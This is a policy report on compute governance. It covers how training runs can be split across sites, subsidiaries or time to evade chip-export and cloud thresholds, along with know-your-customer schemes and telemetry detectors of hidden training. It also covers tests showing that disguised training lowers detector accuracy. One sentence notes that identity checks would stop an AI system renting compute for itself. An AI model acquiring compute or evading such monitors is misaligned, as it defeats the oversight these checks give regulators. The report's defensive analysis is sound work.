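All parts of a training run have to keep working from the same version of the model. In a common method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups exchange the adjustments they have calculated, which are roughly as large as the model itself. For the 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 800 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit connection of the kind used in data centers and about 18 hours over a 100-megabit internet connection.

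Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. In DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Sites can also compress what they send. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, trained it over the internet in 2024 and combined its copies only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

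Covenant-72B, a model from 2026, has 72 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the machines training it spent 94.5% of their time computing, and that its developers compressed the data exchanged between machines by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality.

This is still far smaller than the largest runs. At a common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is one-sixteenth of the EU's threshold and about one-hundredth of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The gap in compute matters more than the gap in parameters, because a developer can train a small model for a very long time.

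Rahman used a simulation to estimate the efficiency of larger runs in which every site stayed below the 16-chip limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Training separately between exchanges reduced effective compute by only 2–10%. Averaging the results of many copies that had learned from different data reduced it much more. Overall efficiency was about 80% for a run equivalent to 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training, but 37% for 10^25.

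Small sites also have too little memory to hold a large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on more data than is useful. In the simulation, hardware for a run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP cost $3.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much as for 10^25 FLOP. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Rahman concludes that such runs are feasible and that slow connections aren't a substantial barrier. At 10^25 FLOP, splitting the run roughly triples its cost, which a determined government could easily afford. The evidence is weaker for the biggest runs, because nobody has publicly trained a model near that size across such small sites. But Rahman's assumptions about larger runs are mostly pessimistic, and the methods are improving. The simulation originally assumed 16-fold compression, and Covenant-72B achieved about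 nine times as much.

Splitting training across a few large sites would lose much less than splitting it across thousands of small ones. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centers, using 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and 10 gigawatts of power. They wanted a way around the limits of local power grids, so companies may split frontier training for reasons unrelated to regulation.

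### RAND's study of detection by cloud providers

In June 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published a game-theoretic study of how cloud providers could detect large training runs. Game theory suits the problem because a developer can change how it divides a run once it knows what providers look for, and providers can then change what they check.

Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer could divide a training run of that size into 39 runs of about 10^22 FLOP each. One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, could finish each in about 37 days. In a provider's records, each run would look like any other small customer's rental.

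Ansari reports that RAND's analysis identifies one signal that distinguishes AI work from other computing: the share of a program's instructions that multiply and add numbers. Electricity use is another possible signal, but a weak one for a run of this size. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the capacity of a 50 MW data center. Splitting the run 39 ways would make its electricity use even harder to detect.

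Splitting a large run does give inspectors more chances to examine part of it. If a provider examined 2% of all runs at random, it would have a 2% chance of examining a single large run but a 55% chance of examining at least one of 39 small ones. The provider would still have to recognize that the small run was part of something larger, and a run of 10^22 FLOP is unremarkable by itself.

The main gap in checks that depend on compute is that customers can split their work into smaller jobs. RAND recommends combining these checks with know-your-customer checks, which can reveal who a customer is and what it intends however small its jobs are. Ansari adds that a provider's records leave out the customer's own machines and its rentals elsewhere, and that software that recognizes training becomes less accurate when the training is spread across providers. Nobody has systematically tested that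 software against customers trying to fool it.

### Counting linked data centers as one

The US remote-access rule addresses splitting by site by applying its threshold of 12 million TPP to "linked data centers" as well as to single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links count, so the buildings don't have to be close together.

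In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart and presents them to customers as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). If the operator of a similar pair in Norway supplied a Chinese company with 500 H100s at each site, the rule would almost certainly count all 1,000 together, and the operator would need a license.

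Other cases are harder:

- **Backup sites.** Two data centers copy each other's files in case of fire but never share work. They replicate data without balancing workloads, so they probably aren't linked.
- **A worldwide cloud.** A company has sites in 12 countries on one private network, and its software moves jobs among them. Read literally, the definition could make all 12 a single data center, and small Chinese customers in different countries could together put the company over the threshold.
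- **A link that the customer makes.** A developer rents chips from two unrelated companies and connects them over the internet with its own training software. The sites work together, but neither operator set up the link or necessarily knows about it.

The last case is the most serious because low-communication training makes it practical. A definition based on how the chips work together would cover it. For example, Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. But an operator can't apply that definition without knowing what its customer is doing at other sites.

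A numerical test would be easier to apply, because an inspector can measure the speed of a connection without seeing the program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s draft treaty counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. However, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that this definition left a loophole for distributed training. Rahman puts the bandwidth such training needs at under 100 megabits per second in theory, less than 1/250 of the treaty's figure.

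An operator already knows how its own sites are connected and how its software assigns jobs, which is the information it needs to count linked sites. The burden therefore falls mainly on companies with several sites, including those whose customers do not intend to split their computing. Keeping computing for covered customers separate would make compliance easier, but chips set aside for one group of customers may sit idle while another group waits.

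### Adding up use by ultimate parent

The obvious way to counter companies that split their compute among subsidiaries is to count it by parent company. If three subsidiaries of one company each rent 400 H100s, the regulator treats them as one customer with 1,200.

The remote-access rule uses a customer's ultimate parent to decide whether the customer is covered, but it doesn't necessarily add up what the parent's subsidiaries rent. Suppose a Beijing company has one subsidiary that rents 700 H100s in Norway and another that rents 700 in Japan, at unlinked sites. The parent controls 1,400 chips, nearly twice the number that would require a license at a single site. Because the threshold applies to a data center or a linked group of data centers, neither provider appears to need a license.

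Counting the subsidiaries together would require each provider to know who ultimately owns its customer and what the rest of the corporate group rents elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security already expects companies to check ownership, but a provider normally can't see a customer's contracts with other providers. The customer would have to declare them, or a regulator would have to track the total.

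Counting compute by parent company would burden large groups whose businesses have little to do with one another. An investment company might own a hospital chain, a game studio and a bank that share no computers, yet together exceed a limit that none of them approaches alone. A law could let such a group show that its businesses run separate workloads. It would need a different approach for two independent companies that agree to train a model together, since they have no common parent.

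### Sharing reports among providers

Seferis and Fist propose to find split runs by combining providers' records. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Each provider records the size and length of every large job, the speed of the connections between machines, and the amount of data entering and leaving.
2. It flags jobs that could be training, using a much lower limit than the law's. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging jobs from 10^24.
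3. A central body gathers each customer's flagged jobs and adds up those that follow one another.
4. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data.
5. If the combined total or the combined speed is too high, officials investigate.

The speed limit deals with customers that split a run into many short periods. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years averages about 10^18 operations per second, equivalent to about 1,070 H100s at full theoretical 16-bit speed. They don't try to stop developers willing to wait that long, because leading models will have advanced by then. This makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but a model with a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if its training finishes years later.

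The method needs no access to customers' code or data, and providers already collect most of the technical records. It can also tolerate false alarms, since a flag would only require officials to look more closely at the customer. But some of its assumptions are doubtful. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, while Megaspeed's 136,000 chips suggest that more providers matter. All of them would have to report, or customers could move part of their work to one that didn't.

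The method also examines one customer at a time, so it won't link two subsidiaries unless identity checks have already linked them. And it depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines, a weakness that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication. They thought this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the experiments they reviewed used models of at most 1 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times as large, which weakens this argument. Their other argument is stronger. A training job normally has little reason to exchange data with the outside world, so even a greatly reduced flow could stand out. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less optimistic, because developers could make the exchanges less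 regular and providers that don't share information would struggle to connect them.

Providers would have to pay for the reporting, and their large customers would lose some privacy. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. This would help, but a rival could still guess who ran a job if only a few companies in the world run jobs of that size. Sending the reports to a regulator rather than to other providers would reduce that risk.

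In GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan proposed a lighter version. The US government would regularly collect totals of the computing that providers contract to each region, including use below any threshold. A sudden rise in small rentals from one region could be an early sign of splitting. The totals wouldn't identify customers, so officials would need another source before they could act against anyone.

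### Lowering the threshold

If a regulator divides a threshold by ten, a customer must split its compute across about ten times as many units to stay below it. With a threshold of 1.2 million TPP, a site could rent a covered customer only 75 H100s without a license. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in 100 days would then take at least 188 sites instead of 19, which would be much harder to coordinate and keep secret.

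A lower threshold would require more people to provide the same kind of information. A company that rents ten eight-chip servers, which costs about $1.4 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, would now be over the limit. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from regulation altogether. The lower limit would also do little to limit inference, since 75 chips are enough for nine servers, each of which can run the finished model.

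Seferis and Fist's lower threshold for flagging jobs avoids some of this burden, because it makes providers keep records without giving every flagged customer the duties of a frontier developer. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Memory limits how large a model each site can hold, so this would make it harder to train a good model on many small clusters. The regulator could calculate the memory from a list of chips, but owners of some slower machines would have to register for the first time.

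### When splitting is itself an offense

Seferis and Fist compare split computing to "structuring" in banking. US law has long required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who splits $28,500 in cash into three daily deposits of $9,500 to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money is honestly earned, while a shopkeeper who deposits the same amounts as daily takings does not. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the person split the cash to avoid the report.

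Banks also help to find the pattern, because they must add together a person's cash transactions on the same day and report suspicious activity even below the threshold. An offense based on intent would be much harder to enforce without these records.

A similar law for compute could forbid dividing a workload to avoid a report or a license. The ban would apply whether the customer split the work by site, subsidiary or time period, even if the law didn't list that method. US export regulations already prohibit acting with intent to evade them, but a specific offense would make it clearer that dividing one job among several providers can be illegal even when done openly. Customers could still legally avoid the requirements by using fewer chips.

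Intent would be harder to prove than it is with cash. A company may rent from five providers because no single one has enough chips, because prices differ, or because it wants to keep working if one of them fails. Ten rentals that start on the same day, stay just below the limit and exchange data would be suspicious, but investigators would probably also need messages or witnesses, which would be hard to get if the customer were abroad.

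The banking rules have also hurt innocent people. US tax officials seized money from small businesses that had earned it legally but deposited it in amounts below $10,000. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was deposited that way to hide another crime. A compute law could include a similar limit by punishing splitting only when the parts add up to a workload the law would have covered. A start-up that spread its ordinary work across five clouds would then not be punished.

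## What know-your-customer checks can establish

A provider can add up everything one customer rents only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. Banks face the same problem, and US law makes them run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they identify their customers, find out who owns them, watch their accounts and report suspicious activity. Since 2021 US officials, lawmakers and researchers have tried several ways to apply such checks to computing.

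"Know your customer" has a looser meaning in export law than in banking. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "Know Your Customer" guidance, is mainly about red flags. An exporter who sees none can follow the guidance without collecting identity documents, whereas a bank has to identify even customers who look ordinary. Recent chip rules combine elements of both approaches.

### A check on one customer

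In the invented chain of companies used earlier, the neocloud Birch rents 1,000 H100s to the reseller Cedar, which rents them to Dogwood, a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing. If Dogwood had gone straight to Birch, a full check would have looked like this:

| Step | What Birch does | What Birch gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity | Asks for Dogwood's registered name, number, address and directors | Dogwood's own account of itself |
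| Verify it | Compares the answers with Singapore's company register | Confirmation that the company exists |
| Trace owners | Follows the shareholdings up to the people or company at the top | The parent in Beijing |
| Screen lists | Looks up every name on sanctions and export lists | Any match with a name that officials have listed |
| Score risk | Weighs countries, funding, size of order and stated purpose | A decision on how much more to ask |
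| Keep records | Files the documents and its reasons | Evidence for a later investigation |
| Monitor | Compares chip-hours with the stated purpose | Signs that the customer's needs or plans have changed |
| Report | Tells the government about high-risk customers | Nothing directly, but officials can compare reports from several providers |

The first two steps are fairly easy. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect customers to have the documents ready because their banks will already have asked for them. They add that checking that the customer is a legitimate legal entity would also stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself.

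Tracing ownership is harder. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If five investors each hold 20% of Dogwood, none meets the 25% test, and Birch has to work out who makes the decisions, which a share register may not show.

Screening customers against a list catches only the names on it. Under the older US approach, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was free of its parent's restrictions unless BIS listed it separately. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes this as "whack-a-mole", because listed companies could keep creating new affiliates and BIS had to list them one at a time. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically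 extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies.

A company can now be restricted even if its name is on no list. For example, if one company on the Entity List owns 30% of a cloud customer and another owns 25%, their combined 55% is enough to restrict the customer. Providers can't rely entirely on software to calculate these totals because, according to Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), no commercial screening tool can add up holdings by owners who appear on different government lists.

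BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after it took effect, and the suspension lasts until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Parker Poe expected the rule to return that month. Even in force, it would not apply to Dogwood if no listed company owned half of it. The remote-access rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so Birch has to trace the customer's ownership up to that parent.

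### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require thorough checks on the few customers that use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to FLOP.

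At 40% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The threshold is therefore about 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at $2 each. A customer with 10,000 H100s would reach it after 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which for this customer would come on about days 29 and 47. If the provider hadn't completed the check when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut off the customer's access.

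Borderline cases should be rare, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much. Frontier-scale orders also go through sales staff, who already check whether the customer can pay.

Above the threshold, a provider would have to:

- identify and verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners;
- ask for a general description of the work and, where relevant, look into anyone to whom the customer sublets the chips;
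- watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would run a finished model but seems to be training one;
- report customers that match a "high-risk" profile, and keep records of service it refused as well as service it gave.

The government would write the risk profiles, which might include warning signs such as unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A new unit in the Commerce Department would review the threshold, make spot checks and order providers to suspend customers that broke the rules. Egan and Heim also suggest paying whistleblowers, since an employee may be the government's only source of information about a provider that ignores its duties.

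One proposal advised against banning Chinese customers from the cloud, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time. It would have required a license only for companies on the Entity List, and only for computing above a set threshold. The November 2026 rule is much stricter, since it requires a license for any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

Egan and Heim's scheme would also have missed customers that the November rule covers. Dogwood's 1,000 H100s exceed that rule's limit from the first day. Under the scheme, they would trigger the 50% warning after about 292 days and reach only about 60% of the threshold after a full year. Egan and Heim intended the threshold to be adjustable, and better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. But they designed the scheme around training and left out inference, so it isn't meant to cover a customer that rents chips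 to run a finished model, however many chips it uses.

### Four US versions of the idea

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who opens their accounts, out of concern that foreign hackers were renting American servers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service to identify their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and certify their procedures to the department every year. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

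This was a light check on a very large number of people, unlike the heavy check on a few that Egan and Heim proposed. They had also suggested combining the two, with basic identification for everyone and a full investigation above the threshold.

The proposal appears to have stalled. Its reporting duty came from the 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The 2021 order still supported the identification duty, but in June 2026 members of Congress were trying to pass a law requiring cloud providers to check their customers, which suggests that no general duty to do so was in force.

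The second version took effect in January 2026, as a condition for selling chips to China. To have BIS consider an application case by case, an exporter of NVIDIA's H200 or a similar chip has to supply information about the people who will use the chips remotely. The details are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

1. The exporter gets a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and sends it to BIS.
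2. It lists the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have their ultimate parent there.
3. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter verifies that military users, weapons programs and certain listed parties won't get access.
4. It also verifies that nobody will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users that the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

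The condition on weights is unusual because it applies to what the computing produces as well as to the customer. A buyer that keeps a banned laboratory off its servers would still break the condition by sending the laboratory the finished model.

The regulation sets no minimum standard for the buyer's procedures, although its introduction calls for "rigorous" ones. The list covers users that the buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, but a cloud company's customers can change every month. The exporter may verify facts "through the ultimate consignee", which means asking the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant details by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the change to add 100 applications a year, with 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which might be enough to fill in the form but isn't enough to investigate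 a Chinese cloud company's customers.

The third version is the remote-access rule of November 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence". They have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This is broader than the test for needing a license. If an investor in Shanghai owns 15% of a Singapore start-up, the data center should find that out, but the investment alone doesn't mean the start-up is headquartered in Shanghai or has a Chinese parent. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion may be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving US exports.

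The fourth is a bill that Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced in June 2026, before it had a title or a number. It concerns data centers in the United States, which the remote-access rule apparently doesn't cover. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), American cloud companies would have to determine whether specified foreign entities were using those data centers to train AI models. The article describes no duty to report the results. Gottheimer said the bill gives companies "the legal clarity they need" to report misuse, which would help a provider that wants to report a customer but worries about breaching confidentiality. Unless the law also required reports, a provider that wanted to keep a profitable customer could run the check and not disclose the result.

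### The customer's customer

All this works much less well once Cedar is back in the chain, because Birch then checks Cedar instead of Dogwood. There are four main ways to extend the check to Dogwood.

Birch could require Cedar by contract to run the same checks on its customers, put the same clause into its contracts with them and let Birch inspect the results. This needs no new law and works across borders. The January rule relies on something similar, because its conditions reach the Chinese buyer's cloud customers through the exporter. The weakness is that Cedar loses a sale whenever a customer fails its check. Longer chains are also less reliable. If each of three resellers independently does its job properly nine times in ten, all three do so only 73% of the time.

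Disclosure would rely less on Cedar's judgment, since Cedar would only have to name its customer and someone else would do the checking. Under the January rule, the names go to BIS, which addresses Cedar's fear that Birch would steal its customers. But BIS can't see how the chips are being used, so someone would still have to match the customer name that officials hold, Dogwood, to Birch's usage records.

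A government could also license resellers and forbid providers to sell large amounts of capacity to unlicensed ones. Officials could then inspect Cedar directly and shut it down if it cheated. BIS uses a similar system for the laboratories that test chips before they go to China. A laboratory must be based in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale, and BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time. A reseller can't be independent in that way, because it earns its money from the sale. It also needs little more than contracts and a bank account, so the owners of a firm that lost its license could start another one.

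The remaining option is to make the seller liable when the computing reaches a prohibited customer. US export law has moved toward this on ownership. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) describes Red Flag 29, a warning sign that BIS added with the Affiliates Rule. If a company knows that listed entities own part of its customer but can't find out how much, it must resolve the question or get a license before going ahead, unless an exception applies. According to BIS guidance quoted by the National Law Review, an exporter that goes ahead without a license it turns out to have needed "may be determined to have had 'knowledge'" of the violation.

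Applied to resale, this approach would hold Birch responsible for a missing name, so it would have a strong reason to press Cedar for that name. It would also encourage Birch to turn away any customer who looked risky, including a Danish hospital that happened to buy through Cedar.

For large rentals, disclosure backed by liability looks like the best combination. Cedar would have to name the final user, and Birch would be liable if it went ahead without a name or accepted one that made no sense. Contracts could extend the duty to countries where the law doesn't apply. Licensing would require officials to build an inspection system for an industry whose size nobody has measured, so it seems a poor place to start.

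### What happened when banks did this

All four approaches assume somebody can find out who is behind a company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested that assumption in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that register companies for clients. They randomly varied whether the emails suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism, mentioned the international rules on identification, or offered extra money for secrecy.

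Those rules call for firms to establish who really owns the companies they set up. In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to.

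The percentages are shares of the replies, and many firms never replied, perhaps because they were suspicious. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But someone who wants to hide their identity needs only one careless firm. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of coming from a careless firm, five replies would give a 96% chance of finding at least one.

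A compute provider can confirm a shell company's name, number and address in an official register and still learn nothing about who controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a US duty to report beneficial owners, which began in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Banks' customer checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover. This measure of success is probably too harsh because it leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. Nobody knows the total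 amount of criminal money very accurately, either. But the estimate does show that collecting many documents and reports needn't stop much crime.

Compute providers need to scrutinize far fewer customers than banks, which may have to check millions of people who will never launder any money. Cedar pays Birch $17.5 million a year, so a $50,000 investigation into who is using the chips would cost about 0.3% of one year's revenue from the contract. For that amount, Birch could interview Dogwood's directors and hire a lawyer in Singapore.

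Banks also did little until regulators forced them to act. Egan and Heim report that US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, both reporting and customers' efforts to avoid it rose sharply.

### Knowing the customer but not the work

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what a customer is using the compute for. A compute provider may be certain that it is renting to a Danish university hospital, and know the hospital's directors, owners and source of money. It still can't tell whether the hospital is training a model to read X-rays or one that finds weaknesses in other hospitals' software. Somebody might also have stolen the hospital's password, in which case the provider's records would name an innocent customer.

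How useful it is to know a customer's identity depends on the rule. Applying the US remote-access rule mostly requires knowing the customer's headquarters and parent company, and the workload matters mainly for the recommender exemption. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a company has trained, so knowing the company's name only tells officials whom to ask.

Providers can ask customers what they plan to do, but Egan and Heim concede that the answers are hard to verify. They would start by comparing the answers with data the provider already records, such as chip-hours and how the chips are connected.

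An earlier US rule, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, tried to consider both the customer's identity and its workload. It added a warning sign for cloud companies that helped train certain advanced models for customers whose headquarters or parent was outside a list of favored countries. A provider could look up the parent, but to recognize the warning sign it also had to know what kind of model the customer was training. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the category of controlled model weights that this warning depended on.

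### Privacy, small providers and foreign clouds

Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes home addresses, birth dates, nationalities and government identity numbers for key staff and beneficial owners. Every provider that stores these records is another target for thieves. Limiting the full check to very large customers keeps the number of records small, and the scheme doesn't require the provider to look at anyone's code or data.

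The risk profiles are more troubling because many ordinary scientists would match them. Possible factors include internet addresses in a "country of concern" and a director's or senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution there. A match is a fair reason to ask another question, but not to refuse service.

Finding workloads split across providers requires comparing their customers, which also exposes trade secrets. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. If Birch and a rival each have 300 customers and share four, they learn only those four names. The method works only if both lists identify a customer in the same way, and customers can prevent that by buying through subsidiaries or shell companies. Competitors who exchange customer information may also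 break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

Parker Poe warns that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership information that BIS requires. A provider barred from obtaining it may have to turn the customer away or apply for a license, even if the customer would have passed the check.

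Small providers would have little to do under Egan and Heim's original threshold. A company with only 1,000 H100s would need more than a year and a half to supply 14 million chip-hours, even if it rented every chip to the same customer. The November rule affects much smaller companies, but a customer large enough to exceed the rule's limit pays about $13 million a year, which is enough to cover the cost of a proper check. A small provider with hundreds of modest customers is a harder case, because any of them might be part of a larger one. It could collect basic identity details from all of them and investigate only those whose details or payments overlap.

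Egan and Heim worried that strict American checks would send customers who value privacy to providers in countries with looser rules. They proposed diplomacy first, then an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for banks' checks and publishes the names of countries that fall short. As a last resort, the United States could threaten to withhold chips.

The November rule relies directly on that threat, which is less effective against a cloud company that can buy its chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

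## What workload monitoring and hardware proof can establish

Suppose Birch, the neocloud in the invented chain of companies, has learned that Dogwood is using its 1,000 H100s and that Dogwood's parent is in Beijing. Birch still doesn't know what Dogwood's program is doing. Workload verification means checking what a program is doing through outside signals, the provider's own records or cryptographic proof. Methods that can establish more about a workload usually also expose more of the customer's business, and the table orders them roughly by how much they reveal.

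| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most computing a customer could have done | Size and timing of rentals | In everyday use |
| Power, network and chip readings | Whether the work looks like training | Physical effects of the work | Readings in everyday use; training detectors tested in research |
| Software logs | Which programs ran, and for how many steps | Settings, methods and sometimes data | In everyday use, but not as proof for regulators |
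| Hardware attestation | That a chip is genuine and runs known software | As little as a pass or fail | In use for chips and their firmware; only proposed for training rules |
| Recomputing samples | That a declared training run happened as described | Weights, data and code, unless both sides trust the machines that do the check | Proposed |

### What a bill can prove

A bill sets a firm upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done, because the chips can't exceed their theoretical speed. If Dogwood rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, they can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, or 5.1 × 10^24 at 8 bits. Both totals are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so Birch can be certain that this rental alone didn't reach it. After two months the 8-bit limit passes 10^25, and the bill can no longer rule that out. Dogwood's real total is probably much lower, but Birch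 would need other evidence to show that.

Heim and Egan argue that controls based on this kind of data require no privacy trade-off, because providers already collect it for billing. That is right as long as the data stays with the provider. If a government also had it and it leaked, competitors could see a jump in a company's chip-hours and infer that the company had started training its next model.

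### How training looks from outside

Training happens in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), work backward to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the update). Inference needs only the forward pass.

The extra arithmetic means that training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. This doesn't settle the matter by itself. A monitor that doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't tell one token of training from three of inference. It has to look for patterns over time:

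- **Power.** During the update, a chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does less arithmetic. Its power draw dips and then rises again when the next step begins, which gives training a regular rhythm.
- **Memory.** Training has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass and extra numbers for each weight, so it fills a chip's memory differently from inference.
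- **Network traffic.** Chips that train one model together exchange their results at every step, in regular bursts. The traffic of a chatbot service rises and falls with its customers' requests.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it alternates between inference and updates.

### Two experiments from 2026

According to Ansari, earlier classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose users had no reason to hide anything. Ansari noted that such software had not been tested against people trying to fool it. Two research teams have since run such tests.

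In June, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

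The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads. It was also more than 99% accurate on ordinary workloads run on a chip model that the researchers had left out of its training data, so a regulator may not need to build a new detector for every chip model.

Taking the readings doesn't slow the chips down, which is a large practical advantage. Another 2026 system, WAVE, uses much more detailed counters that engineers normally use for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long.

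In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp tested a method that doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't been trained on. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

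Both teams also disguised training as other work, and the classifiers' accuracy fell, in some cases sharply. The classifiers generally did better after the researchers trained them on disguised examples. But a customer may use a disguise that nobody has recorded, so accuracy on undisguised work overstates how well a monitor would do against determined opponents. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training considerably, which matters little for a short job but is expensive for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

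Both experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at once. Traffic between chips made multi-chip training easier to recognize, so a run on 14,000 chips might be easier still, but nobody has shown this. Neither team lists reinforcement learning of language models among its ordinary training workloads.

### Ten thousand jobs

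Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose monitors watch 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 are prohibited training runs. A test that catches 95% of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would correctly flag 19 jobs and raise about 200 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited jobs | 19 | 1 | 20 |
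| Permitted jobs | About 200 | About 9,780 | 9,980 |

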